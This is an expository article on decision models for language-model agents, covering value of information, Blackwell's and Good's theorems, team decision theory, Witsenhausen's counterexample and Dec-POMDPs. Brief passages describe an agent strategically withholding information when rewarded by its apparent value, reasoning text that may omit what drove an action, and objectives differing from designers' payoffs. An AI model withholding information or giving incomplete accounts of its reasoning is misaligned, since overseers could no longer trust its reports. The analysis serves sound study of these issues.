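# Decision models for AI agents with limited and opaque information

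## What a decision model specifies

A decision model is a mathematical description of an agent that has to choose before it knows everything that matters to the outcome. Statisticians, economists and control engineers built most of the models in use to describe people, firms and machines. AI researchers now apply them to language-model agents, which are language models that run in a loop, calling tools (such as a search engine, a company database or a payment system), reading the results and acting again. Such an agent usually sees only part of its situation. The people around it cannot see everything it has read or look up what it is actually trying to achieve. Whether the older models still describe such an agent depends on what they assume.

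Decision models have much the same parts, and a company's agent that approves or rejects invoices illustrates them. The *state* is the set of facts that matter to the payoff, whether or not anyone observes them. In this example, it is whether the invoice is valid. An *observation* is what the agent receives about the state before it acts, such as a record from the supplier database. The *information structure* specifies who observes what, and when, including what earlier actions reveal. The agent sees the database record only if it queries the database, and the manager who ordered the goods may know things that are not in any database. A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The *payoff* is the number the model assigns to an outcome, and the agent in the model maximises its average. Several decision makers who share one payoff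 form a team. A *bound* is a limit on how much the agent can read, remember or compute before it chooses. Many classical models have no bound.

"Opaque" means not fully observable, and it can describe either the world or the agent. The world is opaque to the agent when the agent's observations leave the state uncertain. The agent is opaque to outsiders when they cannot see its observations or its *objective*, which is what the agent actually pursues and may differ from the payoff its designers intended. Either kind of opacity can occur without the other. A script that approves every invoice under 500 euros has almost no information about fraud, but anyone who opens the file can read exactly what it does. Conversely, the owner of a chess program may have no idea why it moved the bishop, even though the program observes the whole board. Most of the classical theorems deal with an opaque world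 and take the agent's payoff as given.

### What a signal is worth

Suppose that half of all invoices are valid. Approving a valid one is worth +10, approving an invalid one is worth −10, and rejecting is worth 0 either way. Without further information, approving is worth 0 on average, the same as rejecting.

Now add a signal, say an automated check of the supplier's bank details, that gives the right answer 80% of the time in either state. Half the time it reports "valid". The invoice is then valid with probability 0.8, and approving it pays 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average. The other half of the time it reports "invalid", approving would lose 6 on average, and the agent rejects for 0. Before the report arrives, the agent can therefore expect ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3. The *value of information* is the gain in expected payoff from choosing after an observation instead of without it, and here it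 is 3. At a price of 2 the check is worth buying. At a price of 4 it is not. (Some models also charge the agent an information cost for making its choices depend more closely on the state.)

The language-model agents in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort the user would need to answer it before they interrupt the user.

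The figure of 3 is an average over the reports the agent might receive. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) distinguishes this ex-ante value from the ex-post value, which the agent can calculate only after reading the report. If the agent would have rejected without the report, a report of "valid" is worth 6 ex post and a report of "invalid" is worth 0.

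The check's value also depends on the payoffs. If a wrongly approved invoice costs 50 instead of 10, approving after a report of "valid" averages 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so the agent rejects the invoice whatever the check reports. The check is as accurate as before, but it is worth nothing because it can't change the decision.

### When one source is better for everyone

Although a signal's value varies with the payoffs, some signals are at least as valuable as others for every decision maker, whatever their payoffs and prior beliefs. The statistician David Blackwell showed that this holds exactly when the less valuable signal is a *garbling* of the other, meaning that someone who sees only the better signal can produce the worse one by adding noise, with no further access to the state. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* compares a signal that is right 80% of the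 time with one that is right 60% of the time. Reversing each report of the 80% signal with probability one third produces the 60% signal: 0.8 × ⅔ + 0.2 × ⅓ = 0.6. In the invoice case, the 60% signal is worth 1, the 80% signal 3, and a perfect check 5.

By Blackwell's theorem, one source is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem if and only if the other is a garbling of it. The "if" direction is easy to prove, because whoever holds the better signal can add the noise and then do whatever the holder of the worse signal would have done, so they never have to do worse. The converse is harder to prove. It states that if no amount of added noise turns the first source into the second, then the second is worth more in some decision problem. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved the equivalence for two possible states and left the general case open. Sherman and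 Stein proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction.

Many pairs of sources have no ranking in this sense. One example is the 80% check and a blacklist that flags half of the invalid invoices and never flags a valid one. With the original payoffs, the check raises the agent's expected payoff by 3 over having no signal, and the blacklist raises it by 2.5. If the payoff for approving a valid invoice rises to 30, the blacklist becomes the more valuable source, because it still adds 2.5 while the check adds only 1. Neither source is a garbling of the other. "More information" therefore has a definite meaning only for some pairs of sources, and claims that one agent is better informed than another need the same care.

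### Why free information never hurts an ideal agent

A special case of the theorem has a history of its own. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that an agent who maximises expected payoff never does worse, on average, by taking free information before it chooses. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, found a version of the argument in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Write P(e) for the probability of observation e and U(a | e) for the expected payoff of action a once e is known. Then

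Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ U(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · U(a | e)

On the left side of the inequality, the agent picks the best action for each observation, while on the right it commits to one action for all of them. The left side cannot be smaller, because the agent can still pick the same action every time. For the invoice, the left side is 3 and the right side is 0. The inequality also covers memory. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves that an agent that chooses optimally never loses, in expectation, by consulting more of its own history.

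Skyrms notes that the proof assumes looking does not change the state or the available actions. In his example, from an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it works, which uses it up. An agent that tests a supplier's account by sending it money makes the same mistake. Another assumption Skyrms lists is that the agent is certain it will revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action under them. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that an agent that gives some probability to updating wrongly may have to turn down free information to maximise its expected payoff. Suppose the invoice agent interprets the report as its opposite with probability m. Its expected payoff from looking is then 3 − 6m, which is negative when m exceeds one half.

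The formula does not account for computation, although two of its steps can require a lot of it. The agent has to turn whatever it observes into correct probabilities, and then compare all of its actions again under them. The proof treats a 400-page contract attached to the invoice as just another value of e. The agent could always fall back on ignoring what it has learned, but even that takes some processing. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) reduces the easy half of Blackwell's theorem to this ability to ignore information, meaning that the agent can add noise to its signal and then act as it would have acted on the poorer signal. The result therefore still holds under many restrictions on the agent, such as a rule that its approvals be fair between groups of suppliers. The paper leaves computational limits, which are harder to handle, for future work. A language model cannot forget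 a page in its context, so to ignore the page it has to produce the action it would have produced without it, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

The argument also concerns an agent deciding what to learn for itself. Neth points out that it fails when someone decides whether another party should learn more before acting, as people do when they choose what an AI agent gets to read. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, work out when extra information can do harm in such cases. For example, a company rule might let the agent approve an invoice only when it is at least 75% likely to be valid. After a clean bank check, the probability is 80%, so the agent approves, with an expected payoff of 6. A second free check would move the probability to 90% or 70%, with equal chance. At 90%, the agent approves and expects 8. At 70%, the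 rule makes it reject the invoice for a payoff of 0, although approving would still have an expected payoff of 4. The second check therefore lowers the expected payoff from 6 to 4. Without the rule, the agent would approve in both cases, and its expected payoff would stay at 6.

Their general result covers any fixed rule that depends only on the probabilities, with finitely many states. More information never hurts under such a rule exactly when its expected loss is a concave function of those probabilities. In terms of payoff, the graph of expected payoff against probability must never rise above the straight line between any two of its points. *The Value and Cost of Information* (Tamuz, 2026) explains that the best possible policy always has a graph of this shape. The 75% rule does not, because its payoff jumps from 0 to 5 at the threshold. The result is purely theoretical and does not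 measure language models, but it seems the more relevant one for them because a trained policy may not pick the best action at every belief.

A bound on what an agent can process can also reverse its ranking of sources. A one-page summary of the 400-page contract is a garbling of it, if the summariser used nothing else, so no ideal decision maker would prefer the summary, but a reader who cannot get through the contract may well prefer it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information relative to what a given observer can compute. Under that measure, processing can create usable information, which Shannon's theory rules out. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) applies the point to machine-learning systems generally, where what counts as usable depends on the system's memory, numerical precision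 and training time.

### A language-model agent as a decision maker

The invoice agent has acted once so far. The standard framework for an agent that acts repeatedly is the partially observable Markov decision process, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) sets out. At each step, the agent receives an observation that may reveal only part of the state, and it acts. The next state depends on the current state and the action. The agent's history is the sequence of its observations and actions so far. Its policy maps that history and the task to probabilities over actions.

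The translation is almost literal for a language model. Software writes the task, observations and actions in sequence as text, and the model predicts what comes next. When an action comes next, the prediction is the policy. The payoff fits less closely. Zhu assumes that the reward function is given, but notes that designing one is itself an engineering problem. An instruction such as "process this month's invoices" doesn't specify numerical rewards.

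How much an outsider can see of an agent depends on who the outsider is. The agent's operator can usually keep a full log of its text, while a supplier the agent deals with sees only a payment or a refusal.

| Part of the model | In a language-model agent | What an outsider can usually read |
|---|---|---|
| State | Files, accounts and people outside the context | Sometimes, and often only later, as in an audit |
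| Observation | The instructions and tool results in the context | The operator can log them; a supplier cannot see them |
| Information structure | The tools and permissions, and what each call returns | The permissions, though not the results of calls the agent never made |
| Action | Tool calls and messages | The operator sees the calls; others see their effects |
| Policy | The model's weights, its settings and the surrounding software | Samples of behaviour, one context at a time |
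| Payoff | A training reward, a test score or the user's wishes | The score where one exists; otherwise only what people state |
| Objective | Whatever the trained system in fact pursues | Nothing directly |
| Bound | Context length, limits on text and tool calls | The set limits, though not how well the model uses what fits |

Many models also write out reasoning before they act, and an operator can often read this reasoning or a summary of it. The text is another output of the policy, and it may leave out part of what produced the action.

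Because of the gaps in the right-hand column, an agent's decisions can have more than one explanation. Suppose an auditor learns only that the agent rejected forty invoices in a row. An agent with the original payoffs and no signal has no reason to prefer approving, so it may reject everything. An agent that has the 80% check but loses 50 on each bad approval also rejects everything. The first rejects them because it lacks information, and the second because it has a different objective. The auditor could tell from a log of tool calls which agent had the check. To find out whether the check influenced the decision, someone would have to change its report and see whether the decision changed.

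Outsiders who reward an agent for its information can give it a reason to withhold some. In an example from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, a buyer gives an event a 10% chance. One fact would raise the estimate to 40%, and a second fact, added to the first, would lower it to 20%. If a seller knows both facts and is paid according to how valuable the information looks to the buyer afterwards, the seller earns more by revealing only the first.

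### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about how well these models fit AI agents comes from theorems, experiments, inference from behaviour and observation of use. A theorem is certain only for agents that satisfy its premises, and it is uncertain whether a deployed system does.

In an experiment, the researcher fixes the state, the hidden facts and the score, which removes much of the opacity. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), for example, compares the first plan a model submits when it has to ask for hidden facts with the first plan it submits when it is told all of them. Under the score the researchers chose, every model tested lost more from failing to find out the hidden facts than from errors in modelling and solving. When it had to ask, even the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, submitted an unworkable first plan on 58% of tasks.

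Inference from behaviour starts from an agent's choices and works back to the objective and information that would explain them. Several explanations can fit the same record, as the forty rejections show. Observation of use relies on logs and surveys of agents doing real work for users. The stakes are real, but often nobody recorded which invoices were valid.

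## Team decision theory when each member acts once

Suppose the company splits its invoice work between two agents. One sees the supplier database and the other sees the delivery records, and both have to act before they can share what they saw. Each agent is now uncertain about both the invoice and what the other agent will do. Team decision theory is the mathematics of finding the policies with the highest average payoff for agents that share one payoff but have different observations.

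### Where the theory came from

The economist Jacob Marschak began the theory in the 1950s at the Cowles Commission, a research institute at the University of Chicago. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) names the classical economics of the firm among the theory's sources, alongside newer work on statistical decisions, games and communication. The US Office of Naval Research, especially its Logistics Branch, encouraged this research. Marschak started with the team, a particularly simple form of organisation, because organisations in general were too large a subject to tackle at once.

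Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, explains that Marschak wanted the cost of information to affect the outcome in economic models. Economists who studied decentralised planning usually let managers and a central office exchange messages until the office in effect knew everything, at which point it hardly mattered who made the decisions. In a team, the members still know different things when they act. The model makes communication scarce by fixing who can tell whom what, without putting a price on messages.

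Roy Radner, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Chicago on team decisions, supplied much of the mathematics. Radner and Marschak (1955) circulated a discussion paper that became Radner's "Team decision problems" (*Annals of Mathematical Statistics*, 1962). The standard book, Marschak and Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), studies how best to provide information and divide it among people with common interests and beliefs. *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2011) notes that Marschak and Radner define a team as an organisation whose members have only common interests, whereas economists have often used the word for any organisation.

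### The static team

A static team has n members. Nature draws a state θ from a known probability distribution, and member i receives an observation yᵢ whose distribution depends on θ. Member i then chooses an action aᵢ = γᵢ(yᵢ), where γᵢ is its policy. The team receives the payoff u(θ, a₁, …, aₙ). The team problem is to choose all n policies together so as to maximise

J(γ₁, …, γₙ) = E[ u(θ, γ₁(y₁), …, γₙ(yₙ)) ]

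A combination of policies that reaches the maximum is *team-optimal*. The problem is hard because γᵢ may depend only on yᵢ, a restriction Arrow calls informational feasibility. If every member saw every observation, the team would be a single decision maker choosing several actions. Free pooling of all observations never lowers the best achievable payoff, for the same reason that free information never hurts an ideal agent.

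A team is static if no member's action affects what another member observes. Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, point out that clock time is irrelevant. One member may act on Monday and another on Friday, and the team is still static if the first member's action doesn't change what the second observes. Ho and Chu count a person who has to act twice and learns something in between as two members.

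### When no member can improve the result alone

Comparing every combination of policies is practical only when each member has very few to choose from. With two possible observations and two actions, a member has four policies, so a team of two has sixteen combinations. With ten possible observations each and still two actions, the team has more than a million. A shortcut is to improve one member's policy while holding the others fixed, then move on to the next member. This process stops only when no member can raise the team's expected payoff by changing its own policy alone. Such a combination of policies is called *person-by-person optimal*.

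Charalambous and Ahmed (2018) state in *Dynamic Team Theory of Stochastic Differential Decision Systems with Decentralized Noisy Information* that a team-optimal combination is always person-by-person optimal, but that the reverse does not hold in general. No change can improve a team-optimal combination, whereas two members might improve a person-by-person optimal one by changing together, even though neither can improve it alone. In game theory terms, a person-by-person optimum is a Nash equilibrium among players who all receive the same payoff.

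Radner found that every person-by-person optimum is also a team optimum if the payoff is a concave and smooth function of the members' joint action and some technical conditions on the averages hold. Concave means that the payoff from an average of two joint actions is always at least the average of their payoffs. Smooth means that the payoff has no kinks or jumps.

If some other combination of policies paid more than a person-by-person optimum, then moving every member's policy gradually towards that combination would immediately raise the expected payoff at a positive rate, because the expected payoff is concave. Because it is also smooth, this initial rate would be the sum of the rates from moving each member's policy separately. None of those rates can be positive, since no member can improve the payoff alone, so no better combination exists. The argument also depends on the team being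 static. If one member's policy changed another member's observations, the expected payoff might not be concave in the policies even though it is concave in the actions.

Radner's theorem says more when the payoff is quadratic and the state and observations are jointly Gaussian, that is, when they follow a multivariate bell curve. Then the best policies are linear. Each member multiplies its observation by a fixed number and adds a constant, and no more elaborate policy would do better. Ho and Chu's derivation tries linear policies in the conditions for a person-by-person optimum and obtains a set of simultaneous equations with exactly one solution. The team's expected loss is strictly convex, so there can be only one optimum of any kind, and the linear solution must be it. (Hans Witsenhausen later showed that linear policies can lose their optimality once one member's action affects what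 another observes.)

### Two estimators who would like to agree

Suppose two forecasting agents in the company each estimate how far next month's spending will be from the budget. The true figure θ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Agent 1 sees y₁ = θ + ε₁ and agent 2 sees y₂ = θ + ε₂, where the errors ε₁ and ε₂ are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The agents submit estimates a₁ and a₂, and the company's loss (a payoff with its sign reversed) is

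(a₁ − θ)² + (a₂ − θ)² + c(a₁ − a₂)²

The first two terms penalise errors. The third penalises disagreement, and c sets how heavily.

Fix agent 2's policy and find the best estimate for agent 1. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

(1 + c)·a₁ = E[θ | y₁] + c·E[a₂ | y₁]

Agent 1 should therefore submit a weighted average of its own best guess at the figure and its best guess at what agent 2 will submit. The signal and the prior are equally precise, so E[θ | y₁] = y₁/2. If agent 2 multiplies its signal by k, then agent 1 expects it to submit k·y₁/2, because agent 2's signal is centred on θ. The problem is symmetric, so agent 1 should use the same k. Substituting gives (1 + c)k = ½ + ck/2, and therefore

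k = 1/(2 + c)

This is the best policy for the team by Radner's theorem, and its loss is 2(1 + c)/(2 + c). At c = 1, each agent submits one third of its signal and the loss is 4/3. If the agents pooled their signals, both would submit (y₁ + y₂)/3 and the loss would be 2/3. With no signals, both would submit 0 and the loss would be 2.

| Weight on disagreement (c) | Share of own signal used | Loss under the best team policy | Loss if each submits its own best guess | Loss with pooled signals |
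|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 1.8 | 5 | 0.67 |

As the penalty for disagreement grows, the agents rely less on their private observations. Suppose agent 1 reads +2. Its best guess at the true figure is +1, because half of the reading is probably noise. It expects agent 2 to read about +1 and shrink that reading towards zero, so its best guess at agent 2's estimate is between 0 and +1. The larger the penalty, the more agent 1 should lean towards zero, which both agents know about, and away from its own reading, which agent 2 cannot see. In the limit, both agents ignore their readings and submit 0.

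At c = 8, the team would lose 5 if each agent submitted its own best guess and 2 if both ignored their signals. Good's theorem that free information never hurts still holds for the team, since the best team policy always makes some use of the signals. The theorem does not apply to two agents that each respond to information as if they were alone.

The value of a reading to the team also depends on who else sees it. If both agents see a single shared reading instead of two private ones, each submits half of it, they never disagree, and the loss is 1 whatever c is. So whenever c is above zero, the team does better with one shared reading than with two private ones of the same quality, even though the private readings together contain more information about θ.

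The agents can find the optimum without solving the equations, by taking turns choosing the best reply to each other's weight. At c = 1, suppose both start at ½, the weight that suits a lone forecaster. The best reply to ½ is 3/8, the best reply to 3/8 is 11/32, and the weights approach 1/3. *An Equilibrium Theory for Multiperson Decision Making with Multiple Probabilistic Models* (Basar, 1985) proves that a strictly convex quadratic team of two members who share the same probabilities has exactly one pair of decision rules that are best replies to each other, and that alternating best replies converge to it from any start.

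### Choices that are not a matter of degree

When actions are discrete, a person-by-person optimal choice can be much worse than the team's best choice. Suppose two agents each record the same invoice in either ledger A or ledger B. The team gets 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose different ledgers. There is no uncertainty about the state and nothing to observe. Both choosing A is person-by-person optimal, because an agent that switches to B alone reduces the payoff from 1 to 0. But the team would double its payoff if both switched.

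The theorem still does not apply if the agents can randomise. If each independently chooses B with probability p, the expected payoff is (1 − p)² + 2p². This falls from 1 at p = 0 to 2/3 at p = 1/3, then rises to 2 at p = 1, so it is not concave. An agent that starts by mostly choosing A and improves its policy in small steps will settle on A. The point p = 1/3 is also a person-by-person optimum, because each agent is then indifferent between the ledgers, and it has the lowest expected payoff of the three such optima.

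Continuous actions cause the same problem if the payoff has a kink. *Deep Teams* (Arabneydi and Aghdam, 2019) gives the example of two agents who choose non-negative numbers x₁ and x₂ and incur a loss equal to the larger of the two. The best choice is 0 for both. But if both have chosen 5, neither can reduce the loss alone, because the other's 5 would still be the larger number. The same is true of every pair of equal positive numbers. Radner's theorem requires the loss to be both convex and smooth, and this one is convex but not smooth.

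Arrow's own example has a kink of this kind and is closer to real work. Several managers each know how much of their own material is available, and each divides it between a joint product and a private use. The joint output equals the smallest contribution, so anything contributed above that is wasted. Arrow shows that every manager should contribute everything up to a cap, which is the same for all.

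For example, suppose two managers have independent supplies, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a unit in private use is worth ¼. Arrow's formula then gives a cap of ½. With this cap, the expected payoff is about 0.354, compared with 0.25 if nobody contributes and about 0.417 if each manager knows both supplies. The cap therefore provides five eighths of the gain from full information.

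Yet any common cap between 0 and ¾ is person-by-person optimal in this example. If one manager contributes nothing, there is no point in the other contributing. If one manager's cap is ¾, the other's best reply is also ¾, although both would do better if they lowered their caps to ½ together, because a joint cut frees both managers' materials for private use. Someone has to choose the cap for the whole team, as Arrow does by reducing the problem to that single number. For continuous piecewise-linear payoffs, *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* shows with an example how linear programming can find all the policies at once.

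### What the theory takes for granted

The two-estimator solution relies on several assumptions, although it looks like something any pair of competent agents could work out. Changing these assumptions one at a time shows how much the solution depends on each.

Team decision theory requires all members to have the same goal. The economist Groves observes that the standard team problem involves no incentive problem because the members have no conflict of interest, whereas a firm whose managers cannot monitor its employees should expect some of them to pursue other goals. Suppose that agent 1 cares only about its own accuracy and uses half of its signal, and agent 2 responds in the way that is best for the team. At c = 8, the company's loss rises from 1.8 to about 4.1. Someone who saw only the poor result could easily blame it on bad information, even though the two agents have the same observations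 as before.

The theory also requires a common prior, meaning that all members start from the same probabilities. Basar shows that without one, even members with the same loss function compute different averages of it, so the team has no single number to minimise and the problem becomes a game. Suppose agent 1 believes that θ has mean 0, agent 2 believes that it has mean 1, and each knows what the other believes. At c = 1, if each replies best to the other, agent 1 submits y₁/3 + 2/9 and agent 2 submits y₂/3 + 4/9. Agent 1 adds 2/9 to an estimate that it already considers unbiased, only to stay close to agent 2, which it thinks is wrong. Basar also notes that without a common prior, it matters whether one agent can commit to its policy before the other chooses, which makes no difference in a true team. A team can avoid probabilities by planning for the worst case. *Minimax Team Decision Problems*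 (2007) treats nature as an opponent in a quadratic game and finds that linear policies are again optimal whenever the problem has a solution.

Members must know the information structure as well as the probabilities. They don't see each other's observations, but they know what kind of observation each member gets and how noisy it is. In Ho and Chu's model, the matrices that describe this are common knowledge. Agent 1 has to know whether agent 2 has a signal, for example, because if agent 2 had none and always submitted 0, agent 1's best weight at c = 1 would be one quarter instead of one third. For a language-model agent, this would mean knowing which tools another agent has called and whether the calls worked. A message with only the final answer does not include that information.

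The team also fixes its policies jointly, before any member observes anything. Arrow makes this part of the definition of the problem. It is easy to overlook in the estimator example, which has only one optimum that each agent could calculate separately. If the ledger game is changed so that both choosing A yields 2, the same as both choosing B, each agent can work out that the two should match but cannot calculate which ledger the other will pick. If each tosses its own coin, they match half the time and get 1 on average. If they agree in advance, they get 2. Agents from different developers that meet for the first time on a task may have no such agreement.

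Finally, the model ignores the computation needed to find the best policies and to work out an expectation once a signal arrives, although Marschak built the theory because information is costly. Assuming effortless computation is harmless for two Gaussian estimators, since each only has to multiply its signal by a constant, but it is a strong assumption for discrete problems, as the general static team problem is NP-hard according to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*.

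### Sensors as team members

Researchers in robotics and AI took up the theory early. In *Information and Multi-Sensor Coordination*, a paper from the 1980s, Hager and Durrant-Whyte (2013) model a robot's sensors as the members of a team. Each sensor has a partial and noisy view of the surroundings, and its action is an estimate of what is there. A manager program combines the estimates. Hager and Durrant-Whyte cite bounded rationality, in the form of limited computing power, as one reason to divide the work among modules that store most of their data locally and share only what the others need.

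Hager and Durrant-Whyte found a shared payoff too restrictive for combining sensor readings, because a sensor may be faulty and a team with only a shared payoff has no way to let a member dissent. They call this kind of team, which Marschak and Radner study, "altruistic". In their alternative, an "antagonistic" team, each member has its own payoff and joins a group decision only if it gains by doing so. A sensor's payoff is high when the group's estimate makes that sensor's reading likely. If two range finders read 2.0 and 2.1 metres, an estimate in between can give both a high payoff. If they read 2.0 and 7.0 metres, no single estimate can, and the manager can treat the readings as a disagreement instead of averaging them into a distance that neither sensor measured.

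It is a practical way to handle a gap in the assumptions. The two-estimator problem assumes that the noise is known in advance and that no instrument is broken, so the best policy doesn't account for a broken one. A model could include the fault as part of the state, but the variables would then no longer be jointly Gaussian, and the best policy would no longer be guaranteed to be linear.

Hager and Durrant-Whyte also acknowledge that optimal solutions are often difficult or impossible to find, so they built a simulation to try out approximate methods. In it, teams of pursuers chase teams of evaders, and each member has its own sensors. Arabneydi and Aghdam list electricity grids, robot swarms and transport networks among the later applications of team theory, but they still see a big gap between theory and practice after nearly 60 years of research.

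## Teams that act over time, and agents that forget

When a team acts over time, one member's action can change what another member later observes. Suppose the agent that sees the supplier database can edit a shared ledger, and the agent that sees the delivery records reads the ledger before approving a payment. Each edit changes the company's records and also gives the other agent evidence about the supplier. Control theorists call this second effect *signalling*. It can help a team whose members have no other way to communicate, but it makes the best policies much harder to find, because what an action reveals depends on the policy that produced it.

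### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a problem with only two decisions in which signalling defeats the standard methods. The noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic, which in a static team would make linear policies optimal by Radner's theorem. In the notation of Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, nature draws a state X₀ with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and then

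X₁ = X₀ + U₁, where U₁ = γ₁(X₀)

Y = X₁ + N

X₂ = X₁ − U₂, where U₂ = γ₂(Y)

The first controller sees X₀ exactly and adds U₁ to it. The second controller sees the new state X₁ only through noise N, which has variance 1, and subtracts U₂. The team chooses γ₁ and γ₂ to minimise

J = E[ k²U₁² + X₂² ]

The first controller knows the state but incurs a penalty for every adjustment, at a rate set by k. The second controller acts without penalty but has only a noisy observation of the state. If the second controller could also observe X₀, the total penalty would be zero, because the first controller would do nothing and the second would subtract X₀. Without that information, the second controller's best action is to subtract its best estimate of X₁. The first controller therefore has to make X₁ easy to estimate without moving the state too far.

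Researchers usually compare solutions at σ = 5 and k = 0.2. If the first controller follows a linear rule and turns X₀ into αX₀, the second controller's best reply is also linear, and the cost is

(1 − α)² + 25α² / (1 + 25α²)

The team reaches the minimum cost of 0.96 at two values of α. At α ≈ 0.96, the first controller barely changes the state, and nearly all of the cost comes from the second controller's estimation error. At α ≈ 0.04, the first controller incurs the cost of removing almost the whole state itself.

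Witsenhausen's nonlinear rule moves the state to +5 if X₀ is positive and to −5 if it is negative. These two levels are ten noise standard deviations apart, so the second controller almost never confuses them and can cancel the state nearly perfectly. The adjustments cost 2 − 2√(2/π) ≈ 0.404 on average, and the remaining error costs about 0.00002. The total cost is less than half that of the best linear rule.

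The first controller's action encodes the sign of X₀, and some of its moves look counterproductive on their own. When X₀ is 1, it pushes the state up to 5, away from the target of zero, and incurs a penalty of 0.04 × 16 = 0.64. An observer who knew the target but not the second controller's rule would probably call this a mistake.

Later solutions lowered the cost further. Bansal and Basar moved the two levels closer together, and computer searches by Deng and Ho, by Lee, Lau and Ho, and by others added more levels. *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012) collects the published costs and reports a lower one of its own.

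| Rule | Cost of the first controller's adjustments | Cost of the remaining error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear rule | 0.002 or 0.918 | 0.958 or 0.042 | 0.960 |
| Witsenhausen | 0.404 | 0.00002 | 0.404 |
| Bansal and Basar | 0.363 | 0.002 | 0.365 |
| Deng and Ho | 0.139 | 0.053 | 0.193 |
| Lee, Lau and Ho | 0.132 | 0.035 | 0.1673 |
| Kron and colleagues | 0.135 | 0.032 | 0.1669 |

Kron and colleagues found a staircase-shaped rule with four main levels, mirrored for negative states. Each level slopes slightly. With more levels, the first controller makes shorter moves, but the levels are closer together, so the second controller confuses them more often.

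Their algorithm improves one controller's policy at a time and guarantees only a local optimum, so the starting point matters a great deal. The best linear pair is person-by-person optimal. When one controller is linear, the other's best reply is linear too, so neither can get the cost below 0.96 alone, although together they could cut it by more than four fifths. To avoid stopping at the linear pair, Kron and colleagues started at k = 3, where adjustments are heavily penalized, and lowered k in stages to 0.2. The steps appeared when k reached about 0.4 to 0.6.

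In an October 2026 preprint, Lu and Li prove exactly when linear rules are optimal. If σ is at most ½, they are optimal for every positive k. For larger σ, they are optimal only when k is at or above a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5, the threshold is about 1.98, roughly ten times the benchmark's k. Below the threshold, no staircase with a finite number of straight pieces can be exactly optimal, though one may come very close. To check their result, Lu and Li searched numerically at 192 combinations of k and σ and found improvements on the best linear rule at 39, all below the threshold.

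### Information that travels with the action

Ho and Chu found a condition that removes the difficulty. An information structure is *partially nested* if, whenever one member's action affects another member's observation, the second member also knows everything the first knew when it acted. The second member can then work out the action from the first member's policy and subtract its effect from what it observes. The first member therefore has nothing left to signal through its action, and the problem reduces to a static team problem. With linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, linear policies are optimal again.

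Witsenhausen's problem violates partial nesting because the second controller's observation depends on U₁, but that controller never learns X₀. For software agents, partial nesting would require an agent that edits the ledger to hand over everything it had read when it made the edit. A short hand-over note usually leaves some of that out.

The cost function also affects whether linear rules are optimal. Expanding X₂² = (X₀ + U₁ − U₂)² produces a term in U₁ × U₂, so each action's effect on the cost depends on the other action. Lu and Li note that Bansal and Basar proved linear rules optimal in a family of similar problems when the cost has no such product.

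Another approach is to rewrite the problem as a static team, in which the observations don't depend on the actions. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) does this by multiplying the cost by a likelihood ratio to account for the actions' effect on the probabilities. A person-by-person optimum of the rewritten problem is a team optimum if the new cost is convex in the actions. In Witsenhausen's problem the new cost cannot be convex, since the best linear pair is person-by-person optimal but not team-optimal.

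### The standard model of a team over many steps

AI researchers usually describe a team that acts repeatedly as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or *Dec-POMDP*. It consists of

- a set of states S and a probability distribution over the initial state;
- a set of actions Aᵢ and a set of observations Ωᵢ for each agent i;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), so that the next state depends on everyone's actions;
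- probabilities for the agents' joint observations, given the state and the latest actions;
- one shared reward R(s, a₁, …, aₙ), and a horizon T, the number of steps.

Each agent's policy maps its own history of observations to an action, and the team maximises its expected total reward. With one agent, this is the POMDP that Zhu uses for a single language-model agent. (An assistance game, in which a human and a machine pursue a goal that only the human knows, is a two-player Dec-POMDP.)

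The number of policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. If an agent receives one of two observations at each step and then picks one of two actions, it can face 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 different observation histories in five steps. That gives it 2⁶², or more than four quintillion, deterministic policies. A single agent can avoid comparing them all by working backwards from the last step, using the probabilities it assigns to the possible states at each step. A team member cannot do this in the same way, because its best action also depends on what its teammates have seen and will do.

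Bernstein and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that deciding whether a team can reach a given expected reward within a horizon no longer than the number of states is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. This means the problem is as hard as any whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can therefore solve every instance in polynomial time, a result that does not depend on an unproven conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

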